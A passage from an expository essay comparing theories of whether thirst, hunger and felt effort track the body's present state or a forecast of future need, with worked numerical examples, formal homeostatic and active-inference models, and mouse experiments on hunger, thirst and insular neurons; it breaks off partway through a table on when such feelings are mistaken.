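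A defender of the present-condition view can say that the drinker's thirst reflects the state of her mouth as well as her blood. If a dry mouth added 4 units and drinking removed them at once, the total would run 10, 6, 3, 0. Her thirst would ease early, but only by 40 per cent. For the view to explain almost complete relief at minute 2, her mouth and stomach would have to account for almost all of her thirst, and her blood for hardly any.

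The speed of improvement and the change in the forecast are both zero before she drinks, so they are better candidates for the pleasure of relief than for thirst itself. If pleasure follows the speed of improvement, she should feel none until minute 10 and then steady pleasure for half an hour, which few people notice after a glass of water. If it follows the change in the forecast, she should feel a short burst of pleasure while she drinks. How thirsty she is and how good the water feels could follow different quantities, so an experimenter should ask about both.

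### Which action the forecast assumes

The woman is holding the glass before she drinks. If her brain expects her to drink, its forecast for minute 40 is 0. The 6 in the table is the forecast if she drinks nothing more.

Her brain's best estimate of what will actually happen would include the drink she is about to take. If her thirst followed that estimate, it would disappear when she picked up the glass, or even when she decided to go to the kitchen. She would have no thirst to prompt her to drink, and if she put the glass down as a result, the forecast would return to 6 and she would be thirsty again.

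A forecast can motivate her only if it depends on what she does. With the glass in her hand, her brain predicts a deviation of 6 if she does nothing and 0 if she drinks, and the difference gives her a reason to drink. After one glass, it predicts 0 if she stops and blood 6 units too dilute if she drinks another, so the same comparison gives her a reason to stop.

*Emotion and allostatic control* (Caria and Pezzulo, 2026) distinguishes variational free energy, which measures how well an agent's beliefs fit its present and past sensations, from expected free energy, which Solms and colleagues use to compare actions. It also separates predictions about what will happen from preferences about what should happen. Active inference encodes preferences as a kind of expectation, so the thirsty woman "expects" normal blood in the sense that she prefers it, but she predicts concentrated blood if she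 doesn't drink.

The expected-demand view has to specify both the prediction and the action it assumes. Otherwise it could explain either thirst or its absence in someone holding a glass. The assumed action also determines when a thirsty person should feel relief. If the forecast includes drinking, it improves when she finds a tap, but if it assumes she does nothing more, it improves only as she swallows.

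### Thirst at bedtime and a salty drink

Suppose that on another night her blood is at its preferred value at bedtime, and she will lose 3 units' worth of water by morning, eight hours later. Her present deviation is 0, and her condition is getting worse by only about 0.006 units a minute. The forecast deviation is 3 if her brain looks ahead to the morning but 0.25 if it looks 40 minutes ahead, so the forecast also needs a time horizon. The change in the forecast is 0 on an ordinary night, because she has expected this loss all evening. If she discovers that the bedroom heating is stuck on and expects to lose 6 units instead, the forecast for the morning rises by 3.

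Thirst at bedtime would therefore suggest that feelings can follow a forecast several hours ahead, if her mouth wasn't dry and her blood was at its preferred value. Filling a glass for the bedside table would be much weaker evidence. People do that without feeling thirsty, because they remember waking up thirsty on other nights.

The candidates' predictions differ more when the drink is salty but doesn't taste it. The woman is again 6 units too concentrated, and strong lemon flavouring hides the salt, so she takes the drink for an ordinary one. Instead of removing 6 units, it adds 3, at 0.1 units a minute from minute 10. Her blood stays 6 units too concentrated until then, and the excess rises to 7.5 at minute 25 and 9 at minute 40. At minute 2, her forecast for minute 40 is still 0, so she should feel relieved if thirst follows the forecast.

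At minute 5 a friend tells her about the salt. Her blood hasn't changed since she drank, and her mouth and stomach have barely changed, but her forecast for minute 40 jumps from 0 to 9. If her thirst returns at once, it follows the forecast. If it returns only after minute 10, it more likely follows her blood. If the friend hadn't told her, her brain might revise the forecast at minute 20 because of a prediction error of 3, with her blood at 7 instead of the expected 4.

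Two things could confound the experiment. Bad news can dry the mouth, so the researcher would have to measure saliva. People who hear that they drank salt may also say they are thirsty because they think they should be. A second group could hear equally unwelcome news unrelated to water, which would control for the upset but not for people giving the answer they think makes sense.

### A fixed set point with a forecast

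Published models combine these quantities in different ways. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from reinforcement learning, a theory of how an agent learns from rewards which actions to choose. Such theories usually take the rewards as given. Keramati and Gutkin derive them from the state of the body. They begin with drive, which is the body's distance from its set point:

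D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

H is the current state of the body. The values h₁, h₂ and so on are its regulated variables, such as blood concentration and glucose, and the starred values are their set points. The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts. The constants n and m determine how steeply drive rises as the variables move away from their set points.

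The reward for an outcome is the fall in drive that it causes:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

K is how much the outcome changes each variable. If n is 4 and m is 2, and only one variable is off its set point, drive is the square of the deviation. The thirsty woman's deviation is 6, so her drive is 36. Half a glass would cut her deviation to 3 and her drive to 9, so the first half of the glass is worth 27 and the second half only 9.

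The formula also implies that one need reduces the reward for meeting another. If she is also 6 units from her glucose set point, her total drive is about 51. The glass of water lowers it to 36, so the reward is only about 15, compared with 36 when she isn't hungry. Keramati and Gutkin show that this pattern holds whenever n > m > 1. They cite evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that calcium deficiency reduces an animal's appetite for phosphorus.

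But drive is still a single number, and Solms and colleagues object to this. When their animal escapes the flames but keeps suffocating, its drive falls from about 90.5 to about 64. The fall is proportionally smaller than in their plain total because the formula gives extra weight to the worst deviation, but the model still assigns the animal a large reward while it suffocates.

Delay is a problem for any theory that defines reward as a fall in drive, because water reaches the blood long after the swallow. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the animal estimates the effect of food or water from its taste and feel in the mouth, using associations it has learned or inherited. Writing K̂ for the estimate, the reward becomes

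r(H, K̂) = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

The woman gets the whole reward of 36 as she drinks. Her drive stays at 36 until minute 10, falls to 9 at minute 25 and reaches 0 at minute 40. The model uses both a fixed set point, which defines the drive, and a prediction, which determines when the reward arrives. The disguised salty drink brings the same reward, because she expects it to act like water, but her drive then climbs to 81. Keramati and Gutkin explain animals' taste for saccharin in a similar way. Saccharin is sweet but has no calories, so the animal overestimates how much it will reduce the drive.

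Keramati and Gutkin test their model against an experiment that David McFarland published in 1969. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water, by mouth to one group and straight into the stomach to the other. Only the animals that drank by mouth switched to the yellow key. But when McFarland varied how much of the water came by each route, when the animals stopped pecking depended on the total amount. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals behave the same way, because reward in the model depends on drinking by mouth, while drive depends on the water itself. The experiment measured pecking, so it doesn't show when the animals stopped feeling thirsty.

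#### Why the animal should prefer to drink now

Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an animal which collects as much reward as possible keeps its body as close as possible to the set point, provided that it counts later rewards for less. Let γ be the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. For any plan that ends at the set point,

total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

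D₀, the drive at the start, is the same for every plan, so when γ is less than 1, the plan with the most reward is the one with the least drive along the way.

Suppose the woman eats salted nuts before she drinks, which raises her deviation from 6 to 9 and her drive from 36 to 81. She then drinks enough to remove all 9 units. Eating the nuts gives her a reward of −45 and drinking gives her 81. Without discounting, the total is 36, the same as if she had drunk straight away. If γ is 0.9, the later reward is worth only 72.9 and the total falls to 27.9, so she does better to drink at once.

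#### Acting before any deviation

Agents in the model can also learn to prepare for a disturbance. In a 1980 experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, rats received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Their temperature fell significantly on the first day, but the fall gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal, evidently because they had learned to warm themselves when the cue appeared. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents could either warm up or do nothing after the cue. They learned to warm up because this kept their temperature closer to the set point over the following day.

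The same reasoning applies at bedtime. If the woman drinks nothing, her deviation rises steadily from 0 to 3 overnight, and her average drive is 3. If she drinks enough to remove 3 units, she starts the night 3 units too dilute and drifts back to 0, which also averages 3. If she drinks half that amount, she goes from 1.5 units too dilute to 1.5 too concentrated, and her average drive is 0.75. These calculations ignore discounting and the half hour the water takes to reach her blood, and they assume that her kidneys do not excrete the extra water. But they show that a model with a fixed set point can favour drinking before there is any deficit.

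Sterling's six principles of allostasis include regulation through behaviour, so Keramati and Gutkin understate his theory when they say that, unlike in their own, animals anticipate only by reflex. Their contrast about the set point is more useful. On their reading of Sterling, an expected demand moves the set point and so creates a deviation now. In their own model, the set point stays where it is, and the animal anticipates because it has learned which actions bring reward.

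They make no claim about what thirst feels like. If thirst were the same thing as drive, it would signal the present deviation, and if the pleasure of drinking were the same thing as reward, it would signal the change in the forecast. Later researchers have applied the framework to salt appetite, in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023), and to eating over long periods, in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024). Both applications concern what animals seek and learn.

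### Valence as a rate of change

Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, do make a claim about feeling. They define valence as

valence = −dF/dt

F is free energy, which under simplifying assumptions measures prediction error, and dF/dt is the rate at which it changes. Valence is positive while free energy falls, negative while it rises and neutral while it is constant. This definition makes valence the speed of improvement, one of the four candidates. It is consistent with Solms's proposal that moving back towards a settling point feels pleasant.

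In a simple version of the thirst case, F is half the square of the blood's deviation. F is 18 until minute 10, 4.5 at minute 25 and 0 at minute 40. The woman's valence is 0 as she drinks and for several minutes afterwards. It jumps to 1.2 when water begins to reach her blood, then falls to 0.6 by minute 25 and 0 by minute 40. On this version, she feels no relief as she drinks, when most people feel it.

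The definition also implies that a constant lack feels neutral. Joffily and Coricelli accept that a state with neutral valence can have high surprise, meaning that the agent is in a condition its model makes improbable. Someone whose blood stayed 6 units too concentrated all afternoon would therefore feel neither good nor bad, which is hard to believe of thirst. Joffily and Coricelli could answer that a person who doesn't drink keeps losing water, so her free energy keeps rising. But if she loses water at a rate that keeps dF/dt constant, her thirst should be no worse after ten hours than after one.

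The full theory is more flexible than the simple version, because free energy depends on an agent's beliefs as well as its sensations. Free energy is also calculated separately at each level of the brain's model, from raw sensations up to abstract causes, so one event can be pleasant at one level and unpleasant at another. News about the salt could in principle raise free energy at a higher level before the blood changed. The theory would then predict an early change in feeling, but only if it specified what the brain represents at that level.

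Joffily and Coricelli then define several emotions by whether the change in free energy is speeding up or slowing down. An agent hopes when free energy falls faster and faster, and is happy when the fall slows. The agent fears when free energy rises faster and faster, and is unhappy when the rise slows. Relief comes when a rise turns into a fall, and disappointment when a fall turns into a rise.

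These labels fit the thirst case poorly if free energy (F) depends only on the blood. Between minutes 10 and 40, F falls more and more slowly, so the drinker counts as happy but never hopeful. After the disguised salty drink, F rises faster and faster, so she counts as afraid, although she doesn't know anything is wrong. An account of fear has to include what the person believes about the future, which the curve of F over time may not reflect.

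Other writers tie valence to an expected rate of change. Fernández Velasco and Loev (2024), in *Metacognitive Feelings*, study feelings about one's own mind, such as a quiz contestant's feeling that she knows an answer she can't yet recall. They propose that the valence of such a feeling corresponds to how fast the brain expects prediction error to fall. *How mood tunes prediction* (2020) similarly suggests that a person's overall sense of how things are going depends on how she expects free energy to change.

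For thirst, an expected rate behaves differently from both rates in the table. At minute 2 the woman can expect to lose 6 units of deviation over the next 38 minutes, or about 0.16 a minute. At minute 25 she can expect to lose 3 units over 15 minutes, or 0.2 a minute. Her relief would begin as she drank, as the change in the forecast does, but it would last until minute 40. Neither work applies the idea to thirst, so this prediction is only an extension of their accounts.

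### Moving the target

An expected demand can also change the body's target value, as in Seth and Friston's account of the heart before a sprint. *Allostatic Self-efficacy* (2016) likewise describes allostasis as higher-level predictions that temporarily alter the belief serving as a set point.

At bedtime, the brain might lower the target for the woman's blood by 3 units. Her blood would then be 3 units from the target without having changed. This present deviation would equal the one her brain forecast for the morning, so we couldn't tell from her thirst which of the two it tracked. The present-condition view could explain her bedtime thirst, but only by using the forecast to set the target.

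*Simulating homeostatic, allostatic and goal-directed forms of interoceptive control using Active Inference* (Tschantz, Barca and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways of regulating the body. In all three, the organism reduces the difference between the bodily sensations it expects and those it has. They differ in the generative model, the organism's model of how its sensations arise. To illustrate with thirst, a simple homeostatic model might link concentrated blood to a reflex that makes the kidneys retain water. A richer allostatic model might link bedtime to a dry night ahead, and a goal-directed model, which includes actions, might compare going to the kitchen with staying in bed.

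This supports the idea that homeostasis and allostasis are forms of one process, though they differ in what the organism has to know. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* (Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston, 2015) had already used a single scheme for conditioned responses, habits and goal-directed behaviour. Tschantz and colleagues offer their models as a source of predictions about physiological and brain signals, which leaves open which of the four candidates a person would feel as thirst.

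### A path instead of a set point

Sennesh, Theriault and colleagues (2021), in *Interoception as modeling, allostasis as control*, object that earlier formal models regulate bodily variables towards fixed set points when they should focus on metabolic efficiency. They borrow from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering a system along a desired path, or reference trajectory. The control error is the difference between the system's state and that path. It differs from prediction error because a person's bodily state can match what she expected and still be far from the desired path.

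They distinguish resources that the body keeps fairly stable, such as blood glucose, from the processes that keep them stable, such as sweating or changes in blood pressure. A resource can vary within a range without triggering a response. For glucose, modelling studies suggest that the hormones that raise and lower it respond most sharply at about 3.0 and 8.6 millimoles per litre respectively, close to the limits of the normal range.

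If blood concentration could likewise settle anywhere up to 2 units above its preferred value, the thirsty woman's deviation from that range would be 4 both before she drank and at minute 2, and 1 at minute 25. It would reach 0 at minute 30, ten minutes before her blood returned to its preferred value.

For a process such as blood pressure, Sennesh and colleagues measure performance on an S-shaped curve that relates the pressure to the reflex that responds to it:

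u(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − μ)))

Here x is the current pressure, μ is the operating point at which the reflex responds most strongly to a small change, e is about 2.718, and k sets how steep the curve is. Their measure is u(x) − u(μ), the difference in u between the current pressure and the operating point. If μ is 100 mm Hg at rest and k is 0.1, a pressure of 120 scores about 0.38 out of a possible 0.5. If exercise shifts μ to 120, the same pressure scores 0. The measure can therefore describe a pressure that varies all day, as in Sterling's record, without counting the variation as error.

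Keramati and Gutkin would probably see less of a break with set points here. They argue that wherever opposing effectors balance, one can write an energy function whose lowest point serves as a set point. That works for the balance at one moment, but specifying where the balance should be an hour later requires a path over time.

An efficient path through the night might start at bedtime with blood 1.5 units more dilute than its preferred value and end 1.5 units more concentrated, as in the calculation with Keramati and Gutkin's formula. A woman whose blood is at its preferred value at bedtime would be 1.5 units off that path. If her thirst followed this error, she would feel a little thirsty because of where she needs to be by morning, and drinking the right amount would put her on the path. Her thirst would be tracking a present deviation from a path that depends on a forecast.

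Sennesh and colleagues suggest treating movement towards an operating point as "reward", which they think could make a separate reward system in the brain unnecessary. Reward in this sense corresponds to the speed of improvement, one of the four candidates. Their definition covers how actions are evaluated and does not specify what thirst feels like. Barrett, a co-author, links affect to allostasis in her verbal theory, but a person's feelings could summarize her distance from the path, how fast she is approaching it, or how hard the rest of it will be.

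## Evidence from hunger, thirst and effort

Neuroscientists can now record the activity of the brain cells that drive hunger and thirst while an animal eats and drinks, and compare it with the quantities a feeling might follow, such as the present deviation and the forecast deviation. Most of these experiments use mice, because the researchers have to implant an optical fibre or a lens deep in the brain. A mouse can't say how hungry it is, so the recordings show what certain neurons follow, but not whether the feeling follows the same thing.

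### Hunger before the first bite

The best-studied hunger neurons are the AgRP neurons of the hypothalamus, named after a signalling molecule they release. A mouse that has eaten its fill will eat voraciously if an experimenter switches these neurons on, and a mouse without them stops eating. Fasting makes them more active, partly through hormones such as ghrelin. Until 2015 most researchers therefore thought these neurons tracked the body's energy supply, and expected their activity to fall gradually as nutrients from a meal reached the blood.

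In *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015) gave AgRP neurons a protein that glows more brightly when the neurons are active, and measured the glow through an optical fibre. Ten mice went without food overnight and then received a pellet of chow. Five minutes later the glow had fallen by 37 per cent. The fall had a time constant of 20 seconds, so almost two-thirds of it happened in the first 20 seconds. Video recordings showed that about 96 per cent of the fall came before the mice took a bite. A rubber stopper about the size of the pellet had little effect.

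The size of the fall depended on how hungry the mice were and on what they could expect to eat. Chow had almost no effect on mice that had been eating freely. Peanut butter lowered the signal by 54 per cent in fasted mice and by 24 per cent even in fed ones. When fasted mice could see and smell peanut butter in a container but not eat it, the signal fell by 39 per cent within two minutes. When the experimenters hid it under the cage, so that the mice could only smell it, the signal fell by 12 per cent and returned to its starting level within eight minutes. When they gave the mice chow and took it away after two minutes, the signal came back over minutes, although it had fallen within seconds.

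Of the four candidate quantities, this looks most like the forecast deviation, because the mice had no more food in their stomachs or blood than before. A defender of the present-condition view could answer that the smell of food already changes the body, by triggering saliva and perhaps an early release of insulin. But insulin would lower blood glucose and so worsen the shortage.

The forecast must also include the meal the mouse is about to eat, since the presence of chow alone lowers the activity. If the forecast already counts the meal, the mouse has no reason to eat it, just as the thirsty woman would have no reason to drink once she picked up a glass. Yet the mice do eat. Chen and colleagues suggest that the activity is unpleasant, and that mice learn that the unpleasantness returns if they find food and don't eat it. They think the early fall in activity serves to end the search for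 food once the mouse has found some.

### Whether the activity feels like hunger

In *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, Betley and colleagues (2015) found that mice avoided having their AgRP neurons switched on, which suggests that the experience is unpleasant. They also found, as Chen and colleagues had, that the neurons' activity fell when mice detected food. If this activity is the unpleasantness of hunger, a hungry mouse feels relief as soon as it finds food.

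This doesn't fit human experience well, since someone who has skipped lunch usually feels hungrier when walking past a bakery. Perhaps hunger has at least two parts, the discomfort of having no food and the appetite for food within reach, and AgRP neurons are responsible mainly for the discomfort. An experiment in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* gives this some support. The researchers switched the neurons on before any food was available and then tested which foods the mice preferred. After a single trial, the mice overate a food that had followed the stimulation. So earlier activity can make food more attractive after the neurons have gone quiet, and a recording made during the meal would miss this part of hunger.

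AgRP neuron activity can also rise without any sign of hunger. *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* reports recordings from single cells in awake mice. In animals with unlimited food, the probable AgRP neurons fired more in the afternoon than in the morning, although mice eat very little at that time of day. Either the mice felt somewhat hungry but still ate little, or a moderate rise in this activity doesn't produce hunger. The same neurons also responded quickly to food cues on top of these slow changes, so they receive both fast and slow signals.

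The fast response of AgRP neurons to food is also temporary unless nutrients reach the stomach. In *Dynamics of gut-brain communication underlying hunger*, Beutler, Chen and colleagues (2017) found that infusing nutrients directly into the stomachs of mice quietened these neurons quickly and lastingly, but the smell of hidden peanut butter lost its effect within eight minutes.

### When food disappears

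If AgRP neurons become less active when an animal expects to eat, they might become more active when it expects to go hungry. In the preprint *A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance*, Walker, Lowenstein and colleagues (2025) tested this by recording the neurons in mice continuously for almost a day. On ordinary nights, the neurons' activity gradually declined. When the experimenters removed the food at lights-out, when mice become active, the neurons' activity rose within an hour. Blood levels of ghrelin, insulin and the fat-tissue hormone leptin had not changed significantly by then.

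Walker and colleagues traced part of the response to a group of neurons elsewhere in the hypothalamus that excite AgRP neurons. These cells became more active after food disappeared and less active when it came back, and in a fasted mouse their activity dropped before the animal touched the pellet. Long-term silencing of the cells made mice eat less. Walker and colleagues conclude that the cells carry predictions of the animal's future energy supply, and suggest that a failed search for food activates them.

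Signals from the body might still have contributed. Mice normally eat a lot early in the night, and food in the stomach quiets AgRP neurons. Without food, the activity of these neurons might not fall even if nothing in the mouse's brain predicted a fast. It is less clear that an emptying stomach would explain such a quick rise. A cleaner test would be to give a mouse a normal meal and a reliable signal that no more food was coming, then see whether the activity rose while its stomach was still full.

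Cold also affects hunger neurons quickly. *Cold-induced hyperphagia requires AgRP neuron activation in mice* confirmed that the neurons go quiet when a fasted mouse receives food, and reported that their activity rose when the cage floor cooled from 30 °C to 14 °C within a minute. A cold mouse has to burn more fuel to stay warm, so the rise prepares it for a need that will grow over the next few hours. But a fixed connection from the skin's cold sensors could produce this response without any estimate of how much energy the mouse will need.

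### Thirst during a drink

Thirst neurons also respond before the blood changes, but they don't respond to the sight of water. Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, recorded cells in the subfornical organ of mice, one of the small regions where the brain samples the blood directly. A night without water raised the cells' activity. When the mice could drink again, the activity began to fall at the first lick and stopped falling whenever they paused. The mice stopped drinking when it was back to its usual level. Five minutes after the water became available, neither the volume nor the concentration of their blood had measurably changed.

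The neurons' activity seems to be necessary for drinking. When the researchers silenced the neurons with light, dehydrated mice wouldn't drink, and they started again about two minutes after the light went off. Silencing the neurons didn't stop hungry mice from eating.

The thirst neurons did not respond to water that the mice could see but not drink, to a cue that the mice had learned to associate with water, or to hundreds of licks at an empty bottle. In hunger, AgRP neurons behave as if the forecast included the coming meal, but thirst neurons behave as if it included only what the mouse has already swallowed, so a thirsty mouse beside water still has a reason to drink.

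The early signal can be wrong. When Zimmerman and colleagues placed a piece of cold, dry metal in the mouths of thirsty mice, the activity of thirst neurons fell. Cold water also lowered the activity more per lick than warm water did. Cooling the mouth doesn't improve an animal's water balance, but it usually accompanies drinking. The effect of cooling may explain why sucking ice chips relieves thirst in people so quickly.

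When mice drank water about twice as salty as their body fluids, the activity at first fell just as it did for pure water, which was another mistaken response. It rose again after about a minute, too soon for the salt to have had its full effect on the blood, so something between the mouth and the bloodstream must have detected the salt.

### The gut's correction

To find that detector, Zimmerman, Huey and colleagues (2019) put fluid straight into the stomachs of mice through a tube (*A gut-to-brain signal of fluid osmolarity controls thirst satiation*). Water quietened the thirst neurons after an average of 105 seconds, and salty water excited them. The response varied almost linearly with the fluid's concentration and was complete before the concentration of the blood had detectably changed. Dehydrated mice that had received water this way didn't drink when they got the chance, although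 they had tasted nothing. They did drink if the researchers switched the thirst neurons back on with light.

Cutting the branches of the vagus nerve below the diaphragm greatly weakened the effect, so the signal travels at least partly through that nerve. Zimmerman and colleagues think the sensors are probably in the upper part of the small intestine. They also put salt into the stomachs of dehydrated mice and let them drink pure water. The neurons became less active while the mice drank and more active again when the drinking stopped. Injecting the same amount of salt into the body didn't have this effect.

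Zimmerman and colleagues propose that thirst eases in three steps. First, the mouth and throat signal how much the animal has drunk, which briefly quietens thirst neurons. The gut then signals how concentrated the fluid is, which either prolongs this effect or reverses it. Finally, over tens of minutes, the blood changes. When they imaged single cells in a neighbouring region, the median preoptic nucleus, they found some that responded to all three signals. The first step fits older experiments they cite, in which drinking temporarily relieved thirst even when the water drained out of the gullet before reaching the stomach.

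These findings support a mixed account of thirst better than either of the pure views. If the neurons only measured the blood, they wouldn't respond within a minute of drinking. If they predicted future changes without restriction, they would respond to the sight of water. They seem to combine the present state of the blood with an estimate of how the fluid already in the mouth and gut will change it. A defender of the present-condition view can again reply that every input is a present state of some part of the body, but the neurons' first response to a drink is useful to the animal only as an estimate of the drink's later effect on the blood.

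The results also complicate the thought experiment with the salty lemon drink. If people's guts respond as quickly as those of mice, the woman's thirst would already have returned by the time her friend told her about the salt, and nobody could tell whether the news contributed. A better test would be to give her a harmless drink and tell her falsely that it contained salt. Signals from her mouth, gut and blood would then all tend to relieve her thirst, and only her forecast would get worse. If her thirst came back, it would depend on something beyond the three steps that Zimmerman and colleagues describe.

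Much of this evidence comes from Zachary Knight's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco. According to the Kavli Foundation's *How Do You Know You're Thirsty?*, his group has found that hunger and thirst neurons use a similar three-step strategy. Other groups have seen AgRP neurons respond to food in the same way. In Japan, Matsuda, Hiyama and colleagues (2020) identified separate cells in the subfornical organ that take part in lasting and in brief suppression of drinking (*Distinct CCK-positive SFO neurons are involved in persistent or transient suppression*). This fits the idea that an early signal has to give way to a more durable one.

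### Thirst at meals and before sleep

In 2016, Zimmerman and colleagues gave hungry mice food but no water. Their thirst neurons became more active from the start of the meal and levelled off within 15 minutes, before the animals' blood became more concentrated. When mice had water with their food, silencing these neurons greatly reduced how much they drank but not how much they ate. The increase in activity began with eating, so it explains a diner's thirst after the first few bites more easily than thirst on sitting down.

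The body also prepares for changes in ways that nobody feels, so early responses are not unique to feelings. When people and other animals need to conserve water, the brain releases vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys excrete less water. *Predicting changes in osmolality* (Yang, Wang and Oka, 2021) describes work in mice showing that eating and drinking change vasopressin release through two neural circuits before the blood's water level detectably changes.

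The clearest case of drinking without a deficit comes just before sleep. Mice, which sleep mostly by day, drink more in the last hours of the night. In *Clock-driven vasopressin neurotransmission mediates anticipatory thirst prior to sleep*, Gizowski, Zaelzer and Bourque (2016) found that physiological need doesn't motivate this surge. Mice that couldn't drink during it became significantly dehydrated towards the end of their sleep.

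The surge in drinking depends on the brain's daily clock. Between two and a half hours and half an hour before the lights came on, clock neurons that release vasopressin as a neurotransmitter became active and excited thirst neurons in another brain region, which samples the blood. When the researchers made the clock neurons release vasopressin two hours early, the mice drank more at that time. Blocking the release during the usual period prevented the surge.

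The mice resemble the woman at bedtime. Their thirst neurons were active even though their blood apparently showed no deviation from normal at the time. If thirst follows those neurons, it can occur when the blood has no deficit.

It is harder to say that the mice's thirst follows a forecast. The clock signals a time of day, and evolution has linked that time to drinking because a dry sleep usually follows. A forecast in the fuller sense would change with circumstances, so a mouse that had learned to expect a hot, dry day should drink more beforehand than one that expected a cool day. The woman who discovers that her bedroom heating is stuck would need this kind of signal. Bourque was cautious about extending the result to people, saying in McGill University's announcement that the rodent study "points toward an explanation" of why people often feel thirsty before bed.

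### Present and expected states in the insula

The neurons that drive eating and drinking may not be where hunger and thirst become feelings, so recordings from the insula offer a different kind of evidence. Livneh, Sugden and colleagues (2020), in *Estimation of Current and Future Physiological States in Insular Cortex*, imaged insular neurons in hungry and thirsty mice. As the animals ate or drank, the ongoing pattern of activity changed gradually, following their return to physiological balance rather than changes in their behaviour.

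By contrast, cues for food or water quickly shifted the activity towards the pattern of a sated mouse, but the shift soon faded (Livneh 2020, *Cortical estimation of current and future bodily states*). Livneh and his colleagues think the insula combines signals from the organs about the body's present state with signals about expected food or water from the amygdala, a region involved in learning what matters to the animal. Of the candidate quantities, the slow pattern resembles the present deviation and the brief shift resembles the forecast deviation.

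Livneh and colleagues then made sated mice behave as if they were hungry or thirsty by switching on neurons in the hypothalamus or the subfornical organ. They reported that the slow pattern in the insula reflected the body's real needs independently of those neurons. A cue for food or water shifted the activity past the satiety pattern. This fits a forecast, because an animal that is already full will overshoot if it eats more.

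AgRP neuron activity and the insula's slow pattern normally change together, but during artificial hunger the neurons were active while the insula's pattern still corresponded to a full stomach. If hunger depends on the insula, these mice wanted food without feeling hungry. If it depends on AgRP neurons, they felt hungry regardless of the insula's activity. The mice's avoidance in Betley's experiment favours the second possibility, as does Damasio and Carvalho's patient, who still felt hunger and thirst after losing the insula on both sides. But a brain that has adapted to an injury may work differently from an intact one, and we can't infer from avoidance what kind of unpleasantness a mouse feels.

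### Felt effort

People can report their feelings, which partly makes up for the limits on what experiments can measure in the human brain. Iodice and colleagues (2019) had volunteers cycle while listening to what was supposed to be their own heartbeat. When the sound was faster than their real heart rate, the volunteers reported more effort than with accurate feedback at the same intensity. A slower sound didn't make them report less.

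The faster sound changed what the volunteers believed about their hearts while the work of pedalling stayed the same. This suggests that felt effort depends on the brain's estimate of the body, which may differ from the body's actual state. The result supports theories such as Seth's, in which feelings are a kind of inference. It is much weaker evidence that feelings reflect predictions about the future, because the false sound was information about the present. A cyclist who hears her heart racing may also conclude that she will tire sooner, but the experiment can't separate the effect of that prediction from the effect of her belief about her current heart rate.

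People might also give a higher rating simply because they think a racing heart should go with one. The slower sound did not lower ratings, which counts somewhat against this, since people who were only giving the expected answer should have lowered theirs. A better test of the expected-demand view would keep the heartbeat accurate and change only how long the cyclists thought they had left to ride.

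The immune system also affects effort. Mehrhof, Fleming and Nord (2025), in *An interoceptive model of energy allostasis linking metabolic and mental health*, review experiments in which inducing inflammation reduced how hard participants would work for a reward. Anti-inflammatory treatment made depressed patients with high levels of inflammation more willing to make an effort. Mehrhof and colleagues suggest that low motivation may save energy for the immune system, and they include this idea in a theory that the brain predicts its energy balance. But the theory is a framework for future tests, and current inflammation could make work less appealing without any prediction. Willingness to work is also not the same as how hard the work feels.

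### A proposed brain network for allostasis

In *Evidence for a large-scale brain system supporting allostasis and interoception in humans* (2017), Ian Kleckner, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues described a single human brain system that regulates the body and represents its sensations. They combined studies of nerve connections in other primates with brain scans showing which regions tend to become active together in people at rest. The system includes parts of the insula and the cingulate cortex, and it overlaps with two networks that researchers already associate with memory, attention and many other functions. They argued that emotions, memory, decision-making and pain all rely on allostasis.

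The main behavioural result came from 41 people who looked at emotionally evocative photographs. The researchers compared how aroused each person felt with the change in their skin conductance, a measure of sweating. The two matched more closely in people with stronger connectivity between part of the insula and part of the cingulate cortex.

In *Is "Allostasis" The Brain's Essential Function?*, a critique in Discover magazine, Neuroskeptic called this result interesting but limited, since it involves only two regions of a large proposed system. A sample of 41 also leaves the strength of any such relationship uncertain. If a study of that size found a correlation of 0.35, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.6. Neuroskeptic also objected to the name of the system. Some of its regions help to regulate the body, but that doesn't make regulation the purpose of the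 whole network. By the same logic, one could call the entire brain a network for moving the left thumb. The study did not test whether the brain regulates the body by prediction.

Kleckner and Barrett replied that they had never claimed allostasis was the network's only or main function. They meant that these regions are always regulating the body, whatever else they are doing. This answers the complaint about the name, but it makes the network weaker evidence about feeling. If the same regions regulate the body during arithmetic, memory and fear, their involvement in fear doesn't show that fear is a report on regulation.

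The result from the 41 people doesn't separate the two views either. It concerns how well felt arousal matches sweating at the time, and Damasio would expect feelings to match present bodily changes. To support the expected-demand view, the researchers would have had to change what people expected to face and show that their felt arousal changed before their sweating did.

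## Pain, fatigue, anxiety and addiction when no deviation is present

Even if an experiment showed that felt arousal follows what people expect, it would not settle when such a feeling is mistaken. If feelings signal something, they should be able to be wrong, as a thermometer is when it reads 30 °C in a room at 20 °C. A feeling that signals a lack is mistaken on the present-condition view when the body is within its viable range, but on the expected-demand view only if the forecast behind the feeling is bad.

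### When a feeling is mistaken

The woman who feels thirsty at bedtime illustrates the difference. In the last two rows of the table she is in hospital, and she knows a drip will give her water through the night.

| Situation when she feels thirsty | Present-condition view | Expected-demand view |
|---|---|---|
| Blood normal, dry night ahead | Mistaken | Correct |
| Blood normal, but a noise wakes her at midnight and she has a drink | Mistaken | Correct, because the forecast was reasonable |
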